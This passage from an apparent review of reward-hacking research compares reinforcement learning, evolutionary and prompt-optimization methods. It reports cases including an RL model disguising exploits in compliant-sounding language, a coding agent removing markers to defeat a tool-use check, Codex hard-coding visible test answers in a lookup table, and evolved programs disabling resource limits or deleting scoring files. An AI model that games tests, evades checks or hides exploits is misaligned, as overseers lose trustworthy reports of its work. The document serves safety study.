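Liu and colleagues gave each method 60 plans per rule system. RL used ten rounds and updated the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with a variant of GRPO. Iterative prompting used the same model and the same growing list, but made no updates. The evolutionary search picked pairs of high-scoring plans, had a language model combine and alter them, and kept the best results. Best-of-n drew all 60 plans at once, so it never saw the new prohibitions. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found:

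| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

RL did best on the historical rules, where 91 percent of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 84 percent for best-of-n and 79 percent for the evolutionary search. On the fictional rules, best-of-n and the evolutionary search both did clearly better than RL.

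Liu and colleagues explain that real regulations have many interacting gaps, so a method that keeps adapting does better on them, while a planted loophole leaves little else to find once it is discovered. That may be why RL's lead disappears outside the historical set. It doesn't explain the difference between the synthetic and fictional results, because those systems have the same loopholes. Retelling them as fiction raised best-of-n's result by 16 points and the evolutionary search's by 7, but RL's hardly changed. Best-of-n and RL almost never refused in any of the three sets, so refusals aren't the reason. The ranking seems to depend partly on how the untrained model responds to the story around the rules.

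These percentages measure how many different loopholes a method covers, not how often it exploits them. A single broad plan can count many times. In one historical system, a plan from RL matched nine of the ten known loopholes. The published averages have no margins of error. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When Liu and colleagues ran RL on four other open models, it found only 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes, less than best-of-n found with the original model.

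RL can score higher than the 52 percent it reached on the fictional rules. A model trained only on the historical systems scored more than 15 points higher on both planted sets than models trained on those sets directly. However, that result comes from the best of several saved checkpoints, and the model had trained on many more plans than the 60 allowed in the main comparison.

### What updating the weights added

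RL and iterative prompting differ mainly in that RL updates the weights, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of training. RL beat iterative prompting by 18 points on the historical rules, 5 on the synthetic and 1 on the fictional. Evolutionary search, which doesn't update the weights either, beat iterative prompting by 11, 6 and 9 points on the same sets. A better text search therefore gained more than training did on the synthetic and fictional rules.

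The comparison between RL and best-of-n is harder to interpret because the two faced different constraints. Best-of-n found about 10 points more than iterative prompting on the historical and fictional rules with the same unchanged model, probably in part because the growing list of prohibitions limited iterative prompting. That list also applied to RL but not to best-of-n, so the 7.5-point difference between them on historical rules may understate what training contributed.

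A language model judge also rated how feasible the strategies were, on a scale from 1 to 4. Best-of-n has no rating.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 2.80 | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| Iterative prompting | 2.78 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Evolutionary search | 1.91 | 2.13 | 1.62 |

On the historical rules, the evolutionary search produced much less feasible strategies than the other two methods. RL and iterative prompting produced almost equally feasible strategies, so training the weights can't be what made RL's feasible. The evolutionary search's step of combining and altering plans is a more likely reason for the gap. Its strategies also got the highest severity ratings, which Liu and colleagues attribute to invented details about institutions. It selected plans only by the simulator's score, so an unrealistic plan could survive if it scored well. RL's strategies also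 lasted markedly longer than the evolutionary search's when all the methods' strategies were tested against one growing set of prohibitions.

Liu and colleagues tested stronger penalties only with RL. They multiplied every negative term in the scoring rules by a factor between 0 and 20. Larger factors delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the model found in the end. This is probably partly because the rewards depend on the order of the scores, not on the size of a penalty. Larger penalties might have had more effect on a policy gradient that used the raw scores.

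Other restraints on training also had little effect. On three historical systems, RL found 70 percent of the loopholes without any of them, and between 67 and 73 percent with KL penalties of different strengths. The figure fell to 57 percent with less random sampling and rose to 80 percent with more. With only ten updates per run, the model may not have changed enough for a KL penalty to matter. The study applied none of these measures to the searches over text, so its results don't show whether a penalty restrains those searches any better.

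In five longer runs of 100 rounds, RL's later plans often kept the same exploit but described it in language that sounded more compliant. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes.

### Optimizing a prompt against a flawed reward

If an optimizer stores what it learns in a prompt, people can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether this makes gaming easier to notice. They compared RL with GEPA, an evolutionary method that improves a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats this cycle:

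1. Choose a prompt from the pool, run the model with it on ten tasks and record the rewards.
2. Show the prompt, the answers and the rewards to a second, more capable language model, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same ten tasks. If the average reward improves, score the prompt on 50 further tasks and add it to the pool.
4. Choose the next prompt at random from those that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, favoring prompts that lead on many.

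Keeping every prompt that leads on some task prevents one early success from taking over the search. The model doing the tasks was again Qwen3-30B-A3B, and RL trained that model's weights with no KL penalty. Each of the three environments had a known flaw in its reward:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions. Half contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and on those the reward goes to the hinted answer.
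- **Targeted Sycophancy** has users ask whether a delusional idea is true. The model sees summaries of each user's past conversations. It earns reward for agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, and for a sensible reply to skeptical users.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases and then criticize its own answer. The grader reads the criticism, so admitting a weakness can cost reward.

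In Hinted MMLU, GEPA's highest-scoring prompts for the six kinds of hint made the model give the wrong, hinted answer 94 to 100 percent of the time. The proxy reward with these prompts was 0.86 to 0.90, but the true reward was only 0.38 to 0.40. GEPA in its ordinary form found the hack much less often in the other two environments, Word Chain and Targeted Sycophancy. Only one of nine runs in each produced a hacking rate above 60 percent, while RL models exceeded 60 percent in Word Chain and 80 percent in Targeted Sycophancy.

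Those lower rates don't show that GEPA is safer, because it searched less and earned less reward. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and RL called the model 20 to 160 times as often, which implies roughly 20,000 to 160,000 answers. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched RL's reward.

GEPA's system prompts revealed hacks more often than the chains of thought of models trained with RL. For answers in which a model had hacked, Biddulph and Carroll measured how often the hack was stated in GEPA's system prompt or in the RL model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In Word Chain, among models that hacked often, the chain of thought stated the hack in 1 percent of cases. The figure was 32 percent for ordinary GEPA, though all from one run, and 93 percent when GEPA's instructions asked for hacks. In Targeted Sycophancy, the RL models that hacked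 most revealed it 45 percent of the time according to one judge model, and an estimated 75 percent according to another that more readily counted a chain of thought as stating the hack. GEPA's prompts revealed hacks more often under either judge.

Part of this advantage comes from the choice of tasks. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that need no written reasoning, so an RL model could carry them out without mentioning them. They expect no such advantage for complicated exploits that a model has to work out step by step. A prompt can also cause gaming indirectly. In an earlier version of Word Chain, some prompts told the model never to use a weak link and always to make chains of three words. The model usually kept to three words and did not mention the weak link.

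Another benefit of a prompt is that people can edit it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that caused hacking and leave the rest. In all three environments this lowered the hacking rate and the proxy reward and raised the true reward. The effect depended on how well the editor understood the flaw, as the averages for Word Chain show:

| Word Chain prompt | Hacking rate | True reward |
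|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 47% | 0.39 |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 25% | 0.49 |
| Edited with a general definition of hacking | 43% | 0.41 |

With only the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as the one against including a critique, because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. RL produces no instructions to edit, so a developer would have to retrain the model or find another way to suppress the behavior.

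GEPA's learned strategy is easy to read and edit because it is stored in a prompt, which has little to do with the method being evolutionary. An evolution strategy that changes weights leaves no more of a written record than RL does. But prompts are not always readable, and other optimizers that search for effective strings of tokens can produce unreadable ones.

Two further experiments help distinguish weaknesses in GEPA's search from the limits of prompts themselves. In the first, Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA's second model some answers from an RL-trained model. This raised the final reward in Word Chain by 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale. So a prompt could express a better strategy than GEPA had found alone, which suggests a weakness in the search.

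The second case involved a type of hint in Hinted MMLU where the hack is to repeat an earlier wrong answer, even though the user says not to rely on it. The optimized prompt described the hack correctly, but the model didn't always follow the prompt. Removing the user's instruction raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.87. The search had found the hack, but the reward was limited because the model could disregard the prompt.

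### Where new candidates come from

An evolution strategy that trains weights generates candidates by adding random noise, which neither favors nor avoids directions that lead to exploits. GEPA uses a safety-trained language model to write candidate prompts. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to propose prompts, and found that the models seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacking until instructed to. They think the models' alignment training is the likely cause.

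Asking for hacks raised the final proxy reward by about 0.05 in each environment. The increase was statistically clear only in Hinted MMLU, which had 54 runs of each version. The other two environments each had nine runs per version, so their increases could be due to chance. There is good evidence that the reluctance affected the search, but the size of the effect is uncertain outside Hinted MMLU.

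Even a weak tendency in the proposing model to avoid hacks can matter because GEPA makes few proposals. Testing a new prompt takes 20 scored answers, and another 50 if the prompt does well enough to enter the pool. A budget of 1,000 scored answers therefore allows between 13 and 47 proposals. If the model suggested a certain hack once in 100 proposals, most runs would never try it.

RL also depends on a language model for its candidates, because it can only reinforce answers that the model samples, but it trains that same model. If one answer in 100 contains the hack and gets a higher reward, the next update makes such answers more common, and the model's initial tendency to avoid the hack weakens. GEPA doesn't change the weights of the model that proposes prompts. That model can use the results to imitate higher-scoring prompts, but no training weakens its tendency to avoid hacks.

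This restraint depends on the proposing model and how people phrase the request, so it offers little protection as a constraint. In GEPA, one added instruction weakened it. In SocioHack, models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright to find and use a loophole, but they almost never refused in best-of-n sampling, where the prompt asked for a high score. SocioHack's evolutionary search also used a language model to alter its plans, and it produced the strategies with the highest severity ratings.

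The proposing model's restraint can also hide a flaw in the reward from developers who test it with prompt optimization before training on it. If the model avoids the exploit, the test won't reveal the flaw, and RL may still find the exploit later with many times more samples. Explicitly asking for hacks and using several proposing models both make the test more informative.

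## Reported cases of specification gaming under evolution and reinforcement learning

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew about the flaw in the reward before training began. Collected cases mostly involve flaws that nobody noticed until an optimizer exploited them. These cases can show what kinds of flaws an optimizer can find, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

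### Three flaws that both families exploited

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Lehman and colleagues asked for contributions on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gathers about 60 examples from existing lists and public contributions. Krakovna and colleagues' spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, covers both evolution and RL. They credit many of its evolution entries to Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections overlap.

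In these three pairs, evolution and RL exploited the same kind of flaw:

| Flaw | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The score measures the height of a part that starts at the bottom | Creatures bred for jumping grew a long pole for a body and flipped upside down | A robot arm that should have stacked a red block on a blue one turned the red block over |
| The simulator can't handle very large numbers | A controller for stopping aircraft applied forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero | A simulated running robot, rewarded for speed, caused an overflow error |
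| The agent can collect the same points repeatedly | In the video game Q\*bert, the agent kept luring an enemy off the edge | In the game Elevator Action, the agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over |

Peter Krcah, who evolved the jumping creatures, first scored them by the highest point their center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. To close this loophole, Krcah then scored the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures raised their scores almost tenfold by falling head first and kicking the foot of their pole-like bodies upward. The reward in the block-stacking task measured the height of the red block's bottom face, which also rises when the block turns over.

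The evolved solution looks more inventive than the robot arm's, but this may be because the optimizer could change the bodies of Krcah's creatures and could not change the arm's. The spreadsheet also lists an RL agent that could alter its own body. It developed extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward. Karl Sims's evolved creatures had done something similar in 1994, growing tall and toppling over when they were scored on average speed. This explanation for the difference is tentative because the entry for the long-legged agent doesn't name its learning algorithm.

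The two overflow cases are also hard to assign to one optimizer. The aircraft controller exploited the overflow almost immediately, although its designer expected the problem to take many generations. The running robot learned by RL that plans with a learned model, but the entry comes from a paper on tuning hyperparameters, so selection among settings may have helped find the exploit, as it can in population-based training.

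The Q\*bert agent is the most relevant to the language model experiments because it was trained with an evolution strategy. The agent found a second bug. After it completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the game failed to advance and kept awarding points, which raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. An evolution strategy can therefore find an exploit that depends on a specific sequence of actions. However, the researchers used a simple, decades-old version of the method, which might behave differently from the one that avoided nonsense answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

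Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to badly specified tasks rather than to a flaw in the RL algorithm. The paired cases fit that view. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. If so, one optimizer could game a particular task more than another simply because it is better at searching for solutions to that task.

### Limits that evolving populations got around

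Some of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected involve constraints. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each program by the number of tests it passes. When researchers on one project capped each program's processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

In another GenProg experiment, the score compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and every program then received a perfect score. The researchers noticed because many perfect scores appeared suddenly, although the programs were still broken. Since every program benefited, the one that deleted the files gained no selective advantage, much as with context swapping. But a single program's tampering was enough to ruin the scores for the whole population.

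Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying programs is a clearer case of constraint exploitation. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level at first, then began to rise.

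Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Giving the test the same random inputs as the main environment helped, but the programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and those that passed could copy faster afterward. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. CMA-ES got around Langlois and Everitt's simulated check in much the same way.

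### Programs evolved by language models

In newer systems, a language model edits the code of promising programs, and an evaluator scores the results. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for three months. Each user supplies an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't modify. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python, an object's own code can determine the length that Python returns for it, so a length check can give a false result even when nobody has altered the check.

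The published account doesn't include that user's fix, but users generally watched an exploratory run, changed the setup and started again. AlphaEvolve also has a critique agent, a language model that looks for known loopholes before a run begins. Bäuerle and colleagues found that it caught common ones, but new hacks still often appeared during evolution.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two failures more fully in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They evolved rules for shrinking a language model's cache, which stores information about the prompt that the model uses while writing an answer. Each rule has to choose a limited number of tokens to keep. Rules are scored by the model's accuracy on questions about long prompts, so a rule that ignores the limit and keeps every token gains a large advantage.

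In two of four runs, an edit removed the few characters of code that limited how many tokens a rule could keep in the model's cache. The resulting rules kept every token, and both scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. The researchers found this suspicious and inspected which tokens the rules had kept. They then made the evaluator reject any rule that returned the wrong number of tokens. With the missing code restored, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0 in a test that required them to discard 88 percent of the cache. The researchers' best rule scored 84.6.

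The second failure happened in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. This time the function that enforced the limit was outside the section of code that the language model was supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the boundary, but the evolution software didn't enforce it and its standard prompt didn't mention it. At iteration 1,264, the search produced a program whose limit-enforcing function was missing the same piece of code. This program replaced a legitimate one from iteration 1,073 that had scored 90.7. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later result and proposed that the software reject edits outside the permitted section.

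The language model could easily have removed a few characters by accident, and random mutation could do the same. Selection would keep the change even if the model intended no exploit. In both cases, the evaluator measured accuracy but not whether the rule had compressed anything.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the researchers added a check to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent defeated it by removing the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers noticed the false success. Hiding the check's code from agents made them game it less often but didn't stop them entirely.

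The main experiments in the same paper also allowed gaming, because the language model that suggested improvements could see the private tests and could easily have written the answers into an agent's code. The researchers inspected the logs and the agents' modifications and found no sign of this. Few published reports describe an exploit that was available but unused.

### Cases from models trained with reinforcement learning

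*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies of RL-trained language models. Baker and colleagues (2025) showed that such models exploited the software that runs their tests, and that this behavior carried over to other areas. Thaman (2026) found that the rate of exploits rose from 0.6 to 13.9 percent with RL post-training. This is good evidence that RL can increase gaming, but the comparison is between different amounts of RL, not between RL and evolution.

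Zhao and colleagues also tested current coding agents on 30 programming tasks. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and a hidden set checked whether the features also worked in combination. In one task, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which its own compiler used to return the answers. Codex's compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

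Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. But AIDE, a separate search program that chose among the versions by their visible scores, selected the lookup table. Because an RL-trained model produced the exploit and a selection procedure kept it, the case could reasonably be classified under either reinforcement learning or selection.

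The hidden tests exposed the lookup table, but adding similar tests to the visible set isn't a reliable fix. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests.

### Does more optimization lead to more gaming?

A longer search has more chances to find an exploit. If one edit in 1,000 disables a constraint, the chance of at least one such edit is about 10 percent after 100 edits, 39 percent after 500 and 78 percent after 1,500. If the program with the disabled constraint scores higher than any legitimate one, a search that always keeps its best result will never return to a legitimate program. The cache rule that appeared at iteration 1,264 fits this pattern.

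Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests at each step of the search. The typical gap never reached zero. With Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, it started relatively small and grew in later steps. The most severe cases persisted throughout and often got worse. The typical gap also grew under AIDE and under a strategy that kept refining a single program. It stayed flatter under Autoresearch, which also refines a single program but keeps the best version so far.

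These results appear as curves, with no estimate of how much gaming each additional step causes. The paper's best-known figure is an increase of 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. That size measures how much code a task needs, not how long the search runs, and it explains only about a fifth of the variation.

The difference in pass rates isn't a pure measure of gaming either. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more often an agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined. Such a program may just be unfinished, and a longer search could raise its visible score faster than its hidden one without finding any exploit. Search strategy affected the difference less than the choice of model did. With Claude Code, for example, the difference was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies.

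Gaming can also decrease during a search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite a research agent's code through 99 proposed changes. They tested three versions of the agent on a task not used for selection. Each version optimized small pieces of GPU code for speed in isolation, and the researchers measured how much of the improvement remained when the code ran inside a larger training program. They counted reward hacking in 55 percent of 38 test combinations for the original agent, 39 percent for the version from step 47 and 32 percent for the version from step 85.

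The system selected agents by private scores that the agents couldn't see while working, so exploiting a visible score helped an agent get selected only if it also raised the private one. This could explain the decrease. But the later version also had an instruction reminding the model that private data would determine its score, and the study didn't test which changes mattered. The decrease from 55 to 32 percent amounts to nine of the 38 combinations, in a single line of agents. Even so, the result shows that gaming doesn't have to increase with the number of steps.

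One change in the final agent is harder to classify. A faulty scoring script failed every test case whenever one case failed, and the agent added a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the same access could be dangerous, because an agent that can repair its own evaluation may also be able to weaken it.

### What cases can establish, and why counting them fails

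Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning have all produced specification gaming, so none of them prevents it. The cases from program evolution show that a limit can fail if it exists only in comments or in code that candidate programs can edit. They also show that protecting the evaluator's code isn't enough if a candidate can return misleading data.

It would be wrong to count the cases on each side and conclude that the longer list belongs to the riskier optimizer. The number of published cases is roughly

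$$N\times g\times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of training runs, $g$ the share that involve gaming, and $q$ the share of those that someone notices and publishes. Twenty cases could come from 1,000 runs with 20 percent gaming, of which a tenth gets published. They could also come from 10,000 runs with 1 percent gaming, of which a fifth gets published. Nobody knows $N$ or $q$ for either family, because researchers don't usually report the runs in which nothing strange happened.

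Striking behavior is also more likely to be published. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best ones. They note that researchers usually treat such behavior as a bug to fix, so most cases had spread only by word of mouth. A creature that somersaults instead of jumping is easy to notice and fun to describe, while a slightly inflated score may go unnoticed.

Even with complete reporting, the evolution and RL cases would involve different problems. The evolution cases include changing bodies, circuits and whole programs, while many of the RL cases come from video games and robots with fixed bodies. The labels "evolution" and "RL" aren't reliable either. Krakovna and colleagues use a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground as an example in their post on RL agents, but they list the same robot under "Evolved creatures" in their spreadsheet.

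Some recent experiments do record the cases without gaming. Biddulph and Carroll calculate their hacking rate from every test example in which a hack is possible, including those answered honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports 20 runs per model in a series of text games with a known exploit, where the models could remember earlier games. Two of the five models never used the exploit in this setting. The other three often needed several games to discover it, so a short test could have missed the behavior. Once they had discovered it, they were much more likely to use it again.

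Researchers could calculate a similar rate for program evolution from the AlphaEvolve experiments, because Bäuerle and colleagues logged the setup and resulting programs for all of the more than 2,300 experiments. They don't report how many involved reward hacking, so researchers would have to label the runs for it, including the ones that went well. To compare the rate with RL, they would then have to give an RL method the same problems and evaluation functions.
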